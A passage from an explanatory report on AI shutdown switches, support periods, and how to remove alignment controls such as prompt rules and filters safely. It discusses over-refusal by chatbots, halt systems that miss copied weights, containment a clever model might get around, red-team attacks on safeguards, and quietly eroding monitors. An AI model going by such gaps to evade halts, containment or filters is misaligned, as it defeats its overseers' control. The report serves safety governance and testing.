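| Hotel keeps trained people in charge of oversight | October 2040, when it retires the robot |
| Manufacturer keeps an update from September 2036 available | September 2046 |
| Manufacturer reports vulnerabilities under attack | No fixed date |

For the last four years, the hotel can download old security updates, but the manufacturer doesn't have to write new ones. For the last two, the manufacturer may also have thrown away the documents that explain how the robot works. If the manufacturer had justified a support period of only five years, the hotel would have gone seven years without new updates.

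The hotel will at least know about the gap in advance, because the manufacturer has to state at the time of sale the month and year when support ends. The robot should also display a notice when that date arrives, if technically feasible. Owners of Medtronic's old insulin pumps got only a few months' warning that the company was discontinuing them.

The AI Act may partly fill the gap. A provider that learns that its system doesn't comply must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and this duty has no end date. If the manufacturer found out in 2039 that the stop button no longer worked, it would probably have to act, though disabling the robots might be the cheapest option. But the duty helps only if someone discovers the fault and the manufacturer is still in business.

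Whether Article 14 applies also depends on the date of sale. A robot sold in July 2028, before the later of the AI Act's two starting dates, might be exempt unless the manufacturer later made significant changes to its design. EU machinery rules separately require an emergency stop on most machines, so the robot would probably have a stop button even if it were exempt.

### OpenAI's 35-second halt

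Developers can build a halt system without waiting for a law. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The American bill would require a similar ability to stop "inference", the running of a model.

The delay before someone orders a shutdown can easily matter more than how long the shutdown takes. Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute, so a 35-second shutdown would have limited the loss to about $6 million if someone had ordered it immediately. But Knight's staff spent most of the 45 minutes trying to work out what was wrong, and xAI took at least three hours to disable Grok after noticing its bad replies.

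OpenAI also has its strongest models continually test the containment that keeps models in training off the internet. This is much more demanding than a yearly audit, and it suits a barrier that a clever model might find a way around. A halt system needs a different test, in which staff order a real job to halt and time how long it takes to stop. If 59 randomly chosen jobs all stopped in time, OpenAI could be 95% confident that the system works for at least 95% of jobs, by the formula Gao used for alarm thresholds. OpenAI would need to repeat the test after changing its computers or software, because new kinds of job may not be connected to the halt system.

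The halt system also works only on computers that OpenAI controls. If someone copied a model's weights to another company's servers, stopping the original job would not stop the copy.

### When the maker disappears

A duty to maintain a control has little effect if the company that owes it no longer exists. Embodied, an American company that made a talking robot for children called Moxie, announced in December 2024 that it was closing after losing an expected investment. Moxie depended on the company's servers. Embodied then supported OpenMoxie, software that lets owners run a replacement server at home, but each robot needed a final update from the company before it could connect to one, so an owner who missed the update would have been unable to switch.

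Parents who run their own server also become responsible for what the robot can say to a child. Some will handle this well, but most people who bought a toy didn't expect to maintain its safeguards.

European law requires little when a company goes out of business. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer that is closing down and can't meet its duties must tell the authorities and, as far as possible, its users before it closes. The AI Act requires member states to arrange for a bankrupt provider's technical documents to stay available to regulators. Neither law requires anyone else to take over the repairs.

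The non-binding introduction to the Cyber Resilience Act encourages manufacturers to consider releasing their source code when support ends, either publicly or to a company that commits to continuing the repairs. The code alone may not be enough, because a robot that accepts only signed updates will reject repairs from anyone without the signing key.

Publishing the key would solve that problem but leave every robot of that model as vulnerable as the computers affected by PKfail. It would be safer to transfer the key to a successor that agrees to maintain the robots, or to let each owner install their own key. The law should probably also restrict who can buy such keys, because a liquidator has to raise money for creditors and may sell a key that controls 10,000 robots to the highest bidder even if another buyer would be more responsible.

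A manufacturer could pay for this work by putting money into a protected fund when it sells each robot. If two engineers at €150,000 a year each can maintain those 10,000 robots, seven years of support costs €2.1 million, or €210 per robot. That would be a small share of the price of a hotel robot, but a large share of the price of a cheap toy.

### Whether a compulsory switch is a target

The main objection to requiring shutdown switches is that attackers can use them too, for as long as they exist. Something similar has happened with compulsory access to telephone networks. In 2004 and 2005, intruders at Vodafone Greece tapped about 100 mobile phones, including the prime minister's. *The Athens Affair* (Prevelakis and Spinellis, 2007) explains that the intruders used wiretapping software that Ericsson had built into its equipment for lawful investigations. Vodafone hadn't bought the product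 for managing such taps, so the software was a dormant feature it had no reason to watch.

A hosted AI service already has an off switch, because the company controls the servers. Under the American bill, officials would send an order and the company's staff would carry it out. Officials would have no key or direct connection, so an attacker would have to deceive the staff or break into controls that would exist anyway. Staff can guard against a forged order by confirming it through a second channel, which takes a few minutes.

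This reply is less convincing for the British amendment, which would create a special channel for shutdown orders, and for robots, whose makers might have to add a remote stop. In both cases the switch would be a new target for attackers. A law that requires such a switch should also require it to verify who sent the command, a check that the train brakes and the Go1's radio cut-off lacked.

Governments could also misuse a switch. NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence* says that the US government forced Anthropic to turn off its Claude Mythos and Fable models, cutting off British users without warning. If that is accurate, a government can get a model shut down without a kill-switch law, and such a law could improve matters by setting conditions for shutdowns and allowing appeals.

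The American bill's protections against misuse are fairly weak. A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider an order, and the request would count as refused if the department didn't reply within five days. The company could also go to court, but the order would stay in force while the department reconsidered, and the bill sets no limit on how long an order could last. It would make sense for orders to expire after a set period, such as 14 days, unless the department justified renewing them. This would make a mistaken or political shutdown harder to prolong while keeping the switch available for future emergencies.

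## How to remove an alignment control safely

Lawmakers have written much more about installing controls than about removing them. AI developers remove controls quite often, mostly instructions that newer models no longer need. Their published accounts help show what a careful removal should include.

### What developers have removed

In July 2026 Anthropic deleted more than 80% of the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding tool, for Opus 5 and Fable 5. *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) explains that engineers had found contradictory instructions, such as one to document code as appropriate and another to add no comments. The rule against comments dated from older models, which often wrote incorrect ones. Anthropic had known the rule was sometimes wrong but accepted that to avoid bad comments. The new prompt asks Claude to match the style of the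 surrounding code.

Anthropic found "no measurable loss" on its coding evaluations, which is good evidence about the effect of removing a rule on comments. But Anthropic says some of the old guidance was there to prevent worst cases, such as Claude deleting files. A coding test could easily miss a small rise in such rare accidents, and the article gives no figures for them.

Keeping old rules can also make newer models perform worse. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) compared OpenAI models on reasoning problems and found that detailed constraints helped GPT-4o the most but made GPT-5 worse. Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, describes a reviewer whose instructions for making slides gave terrible results with Fable until he deleted many of them.

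Anthropic also publishes the prompts for its chat apps, so outsiders can compare versions. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, found that Anthropic had dropped a note saying that Donald Trump was president, which the new model no longer needed because its knowledge ran to January 2026. Anthropic had also dropped a rule against saying "genuinely", "honestly" or "straightforward", presumably because the new model had lost the habit. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, reported that the same rule appeared in the prompt for Fable 5.1 less than five months later. Fable is a different model, so dropping the rule for Opus may well have been right, but a bad habit that one model has lost can return in a later one.

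Most of these deleted rules made up for something a model did badly. Anthropic's rules against serious harm mostly grew over the same period. Anthropic greatly expanded the child safety section for Opus 4.7 and added a section on disordered eating, and it added a rule to Fable 5.1's prompt against telling anyone that self-harm works. The main exception is that Anthropic, without giving a reason, cut a paragraph from Fable 5.1's prompt against encouraging people to rely on Claude too much or to keep talking.

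In February 2025, OpenAI removed the orange boxes that warned ChatGPT users when they might have broken its content policy. *OpenAI strips warnings from ChatGPT, but its content policy hasnt changed* (2025) reports that a product manager also asked users for examples of "gratuitous / unexplainable denials". OpenAI called the change purely cosmetic, according to *OpenAI tries to ‘uncensor’ ChatGPT*. The model's answers may not have changed, but warnings are meant to affect users, and OpenAI doesn't seem to have published anything on whether users behaved differently without them.

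A month later, OpenAI loosened its rules on generating images. Willison (2025), in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, quotes OpenAI's Joanne Jang on moving from "blanket refusals in sensitive areas" to a more precise approach. Narrowing a rule like this is often better than keeping it unchanged or deleting it, and might have been better for Google's gorilla block.

### A removal procedure

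Software engineers and governments already know a lot about retiring systems. Google distinguishes advisory deprecation, which has no deadline, from compulsory deprecation, which sets a date when the old system will stop working. In Google's experience, an advisory warning slightly reduces new use of an old system but rarely gets existing users to leave. A compulsory deadline works only if the team in charge has enough staff to help users move and the power to cut off those who ignore the deadline.

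Australian government agencies have to follow the Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI technical standard* (2025). *Statement 40* of the standard requires agencies to make a plan before shutting down an AI system, and *Statement 41* covers the shutdown itself. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, an EU training text, gives similar advice and adds that an old system and its replacement may need to run side by side for a while.

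These sources are about retiring whole systems or pieces of software. The last column of the table extends their advice to a different task, removing a safeguard from an AI system that keeps running, so the guidance in that column is not established practice.

| Step | Established practice | Extension to a single safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| List the controls and their owners | Google: give each removal an explicit owner | Include controls in prompts, filters and trained weights |
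| Recover the original reason | Digital Transformation Agency: state why the system is closing | Find out what harm the control was meant to prevent |
| Find what depends on it | Both: look for dependencies before removal | Include people who relaxed other safeguards because of it |
| Test without it | Google: announce planned outages | Measure harmful outputs in a test copy first |
| Add a compensating control | Digital Transformation Agency: identify alternatives that keep the service going | Make sure the alternative prevents the same harm |
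| Remove in stages, with a way back | EU training text: phase out critical systems gradually | Set a date for deleting the way back |
| Confirm removal on every copy | Digital Transformation Agency: shut down every component | Check that the control no longer acts anywhere |
| Keep a record | Digital Transformation Agency: keep compliance records | Include the test results and any objections |

Suppose a bank's chatbot has a filter that blocks every reply containing an account number. The bank added it in 2024, when an older model sometimes gave customers other people's details. Now the filter mostly annoys customers who want their own account number.

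The bank should begin by putting someone in charge. Google found that a removal makes little progress without an explicit owner, and that people who do it as a side project tend to put it off in favour of new features. AI developers may lack such owners. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) used developers' public documents to model a typical company. The documents described how developers enforce rules on what an AI agent may do, but not who keeps those rules up to date. Developers may have people doing this without saying so publicly.

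The owner then has to find out why the filter exists. The best source is a report of the original incident. Without one, the rule itself is a clue. *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* (Willison, 2025) compares system prompts to warning signs, which suggest that somebody once did something stupid. But it's easy to guess wrong. A regulator might have required the bank's filter, in which case a better model wouldn't make it obsolete.

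Other parts of the bank may depend on the filter in ways its designers never intended. Google cites Hyrum's Law, which holds that the more users a system has, the more likely some of them are to rely on unplanned behaviour. The fraud team might treat a sudden rise in blocked replies as a sign that someone is trying to get account numbers. Engineers can find such a dependency by searching code and logs. They are less likely to discover this way that a manager gave the chatbot access to more records because the filter was there, so they also have to ask staff.

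If tests show that the chatbot still reveals other people's details, the bank needs a compensating control, such as giving the chatbot only the logged-in customer's records. This is better than the filter because the chatbot can't reveal data it never received, and customers can see their own account numbers. The bank should have the new control working before it removes the old one, just as Microsoft had to install new start-up keys before revoking the old ones.

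The bank could then turn the filter off for 1% of conversations. If the chatbot sends 10,000 replies a day, that is about 700 unfiltered replies a week. A week without leaks would be good evidence only that leaks occur in fewer than about one in 230 replies. Staged removal can therefore catch gross mistakes, such as a new control that someone forgot to switch on, but it can't replace a proper test for rare failures.

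During the staged removal, the bank needs a quick way to restore the filter and should check that restoring it works with the current model. It should also set a date for deleting the filter's code, perhaps 90 days after full removal. Otherwise the restore option becomes a dormant feature like the one that caused Knight Capital's trading losses. The bank can still recover the code after deletion if it keeps a searchable history, as Google does.

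To confirm the removal, engineers can have each server send a test reply containing a made-up account number and see whether it gets through. Reading the official settings isn't enough. Fable 5.1's published prompt no longer mentions a tool that lets Claude end abusive conversations, but when Willison asked the model about the tool, its reply included rules for using it. According to the reply, the rules came from instructions that Anthropic adds separately and doesn't publish. Agents can also save notes, so an old rule might remain in one agent's memory. The Digital Transformation Agency has added a requirement to retire each agent's memory, tools and logs when an agency shuts down a system of agents.

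The final record should cover the reason for the filter, the tests, who approved the removal, who objected, and how to restore it. If a later model starts leaking details again, the bank won't have to design a response from scratch. Customers may also need a notice explaining what protection remains. OpenAI's *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT* is a good example. It tells parents that switching off one filter for a teenager's account removes only that filter and that other protections may still apply.

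### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose the bank will accept the chatbot revealing another customer's details in fewer than one in 100,000 replies. A limit like this should depend on how bad the harm is, as the break-even rate for gorilla labels did.

Gao's formula for alarm thresholds also applies here. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean replies in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives *np* ≈ 3 when *p* is small, so *n* replies without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that the rate is below one in 100,000, the bank needs about 300,000 clean replies in a row.

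A bank whose assistant sends 10,000 replies a day could collect 300,000 replies in a month by running an unfiltered copy in the background, while customers still see only filtered replies. If none of them contained a leak, that would support a limit of one leak in 100,000 replies. But that limit would allow a leak every ten days on average, and a bank would probably want a stricter one. A limit of one in a million would take three million clean replies, or 300 days.

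Good systems can fail this test. A chatbot that leaks once in a million replies leaks a tenth as often as the original limit allows, yet it has about a one in four chance of leaking at least once in 300,000 replies. The bank could plan a larger test that allows one failure, which takes about 474,000 replies. It has to choose this before testing starts, because a team that keeps extending a test until the system passes will eventually pass some bad systems.

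The bank also has to recognize leaks when they happen. If it checks with a program that misses 20% of them, it needs 375,000 replies with no leaks found. The replies have to be independent too, because asking 3,000 questions 100 times each produces 300,000 replies but mostly measures how the chatbot handles those 3,000 questions.

The calculation also assumes that future questions will resemble the test questions, but customers change what they ask. Suppose the bank starts offering joint accounts, 1% of questions are about them, and the chatbot leaks details in one of every 500 replies to those questions. Those leaks alone would amount to one in every 50,000 replies, twice the limit, even though the original test was sound.

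Attackers break the assumption much more badly because they look for questions that make the chatbot fail. Suppose an odd phrasing makes it leak every time, but only one ordinary customer in ten million would use it. A test with 300,000 ordinary questions has a 97% chance of missing that phrasing, and a test with three million would probably miss it too. If a fraudster finds the phrasing and posts it online, and it then appears in one question in 10,000, the leak rate will be ten times the limit.

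The bank needs to measure how much effort the filter adds for attackers. It can pay skilled people to try to get another customer's details, with and without the filter, and record how long they take. If they need 200 hours with the filter and two hours without it, the filter still slows attackers greatly, even if the ordinary test found no problems. If they take about two hours either way, the filter does very little against attackers.

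### Changing the safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets one out for an imagined AI assistant that could help an amateur cause large-scale harm. The developer must show that expected harm stays below a chosen threshold.

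The argument starts with a test in which hired attackers, called a red team, try to get harmful requests past the safeguards. The developer measures how long they take, estimates how many real amateurs would put in that much effort, and uses this to estimate the harm the assistant would add. The red team keeps working after release, and the developer commits to correcting any rise in risk before it crosses the threshold. In the example, the developer commits to doing this within a month.

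The safety case includes the claim that the safeguards will stay in place and keep working for as long as the assistant is deployed. Removing one makes that claim false. The red team's results also came from a system that still had the safeguard, so the developer has to repeat the attacks with only the remaining safeguards, estimate the harm again, and show that it is still below the threshold. The developer should do this before removing the safeguard.

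The safeguards in this example also depend on each other. A filter on the assistant's replies blocks harmful answers, helps identify users to ban, and supplies examples for training the assistant to resist new attacks. If the developer removes the filter because the assistant now refuses most harmful requests by itself, the bans and the training may get worse. A red-team test lasting a few days could miss this, because the effects of training take time to appear.

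The safety case should also cover how the developer would restore the control. If the case relies on correcting problems within a month, but restoring the filter would take two months, the developer needs a faster response, such as restricting access to the assistant.

OpenAI has started to use safety cases for training its most advanced models. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls them an "aspirational north star" and says it's hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. According to a Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone outside the team that wrote the case must look for flaws in it and write a dissent, and each senior reviewer can veto the training run. OpenAI also wants a plan for pausing the affected runs if a new problem could invalidate the case. These rules are for training, but they would suit removing a major safeguard just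 as well.

Carlucci and colleagues propose that safeguards should always match or exceed the abilities of the model in use. If a company finds that a model's abilities exceed its safeguards, it should strengthen the safeguards or limit what the model can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* similarly requires sufficient safeguards before OpenAI deploys a model that crosses a "High" capability threshold. A group of senior staff recommends the safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

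This sets a minimum, so a company can't use it to judge when it has too many safeguards. Nor does it imply that safeguards should shrink as models improve. A more capable model may need fewer reminders about its own mistakes, but it can also give more help to someone who wants to misuse it. So a company that installs a new model should check for safeguards that have become too weak as well as those that have become unnecessary. Such a review would produce roughly what Anthropic's prompts show, with fewer rules about style and more about self-harm and child safety.

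### Behaviour in the weights

Developers can't delete a trained behaviour like a line in a prompt. They can weaken it by retraining the model, but this may damage something else the model has learned. The EU training text warns of catastrophic forgetting, in which training a model on a new task overwrites what it learned from an old one. A developer who trains a model to stop refusing harmless medical questions might also make it less likely to refuse dangerous ones.

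The procedure still works if the developer treats the retrained model as a new product and retires the old one. The new model has to pass all the safety tests, including those for behaviour nobody meant to change, and the old model should stay available until the new one passes. Nobody can prove that the old behaviour is completely gone, but a developer can show that it occurs less often than some limit in ordinary use and is hard for attackers to bring back. Retraining does not change copies of the old weights that other people have downloaded.

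It also makes sense to keep temporary rules out of the weights, because a line in the prompt is much easier to remove. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025) found that Anthropic had cut the tool's prompt from 188 lines to 169, and suggested that training had replaced some of the quick fixes. That works well for a fix that will always be useful, but a rule that will probably be obsolete in a year is better left in the prompt.

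### Safeguards that cover for each other

Suppose a company's chatbot gets 10,000 harmful requests a year, and two filters each catch the same 9,900 of them. One team switches off its filter in a test, finds that only 100 requests still get through, and concludes that its filter is redundant. The other team runs the same test on its own filter and gets the same result. Both teams are right, but if both remove their filters, all 10,000 requests get through.

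When two filters overlap, one can break without anyone noticing because the other still catches everything the broken one should have caught. Carlucci and colleagues worry about a slower failure, in which staff remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything real, grant more exceptions and forget to update the prompt after installing a new model. Each decision weakens the controls, even though it looks reasonable. The paper bases this prediction on public documents and doesn't have the internal data to show that it happens.

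The company can avoid the problem by running both filters on every test request and recording each one's verdict separately, instead of stopping when one of them blocks the request. A single set of tests then shows what would happen without either filter or without both. This doesn't work as well for controls that change the conversation, such as the model's own refusals, so the company has to test some of those combinations directly. With five such controls, sixteen tests would cover all five switched on, each one switched off alone, and every pair switched off together. The company should also remove only one control at a time and repeat the tests before removing another.

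### "Obsolete" as an excuse

A company that makes money from a less restricted product has a reason to decide its restrictions are obsolete. In April 2025 OpenAI said it would stop testing models before release for the risk that they could persuade or manipulate people, as Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, wondered in an email to Fortune (2025) whether OpenAI was just "chasing revenues".

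The paragraph on over-reliance that Anthropic removed from Fable 5.1's prompt raises the same suspicion. Breunig thinks the paragraph was at best making Claude end conversations too abruptly and at worst driving users away from Anthropic. Both could be true, since an instruction that makes people leave a conversation sooner will probably reduce use whether or not leaving is good for them.

A company's commercial motive for removing a control doesn't show that the control is still needed. Useless restrictions annoy customers, so a company will often profit from removing the controls it ought to remove. Companies also have selfish reasons to add restrictions. Willison noticed that Anthropic's long new rule against reproducing song lyrics appeared within days of news that two music publishers were suing the company.

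More useful questions are what evidence Anthropic had for deleting the paragraph and when it chose its standard. Anthropic could run a few thousand conversations with and without the paragraph, then count how often Claude invites people to keep talking and how often it ends a conversation too abruptly. If Claude rarely invites people to stay in either case, the paragraph was probably obsolete. If the invitations become much more common without it, Anthropic should restore the paragraph or write a narrower one. Anthropic may already have run a similar test, but it hasn't published the results.

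The company should set the pass mark before it sees the results, and someone who isn't responsible for the product's revenue should be able to block the removal. OpenAI's dissents and vetoes would help, although the people who write the dissents and use the vetoes still work for OpenAI. Publishing the evidence matters most when the users at risk can't see the change. Customers will complain if a chatbot starts using too many bullet points, but someone who is slowly becoming dependent on it may never notice that a rule has been removed.
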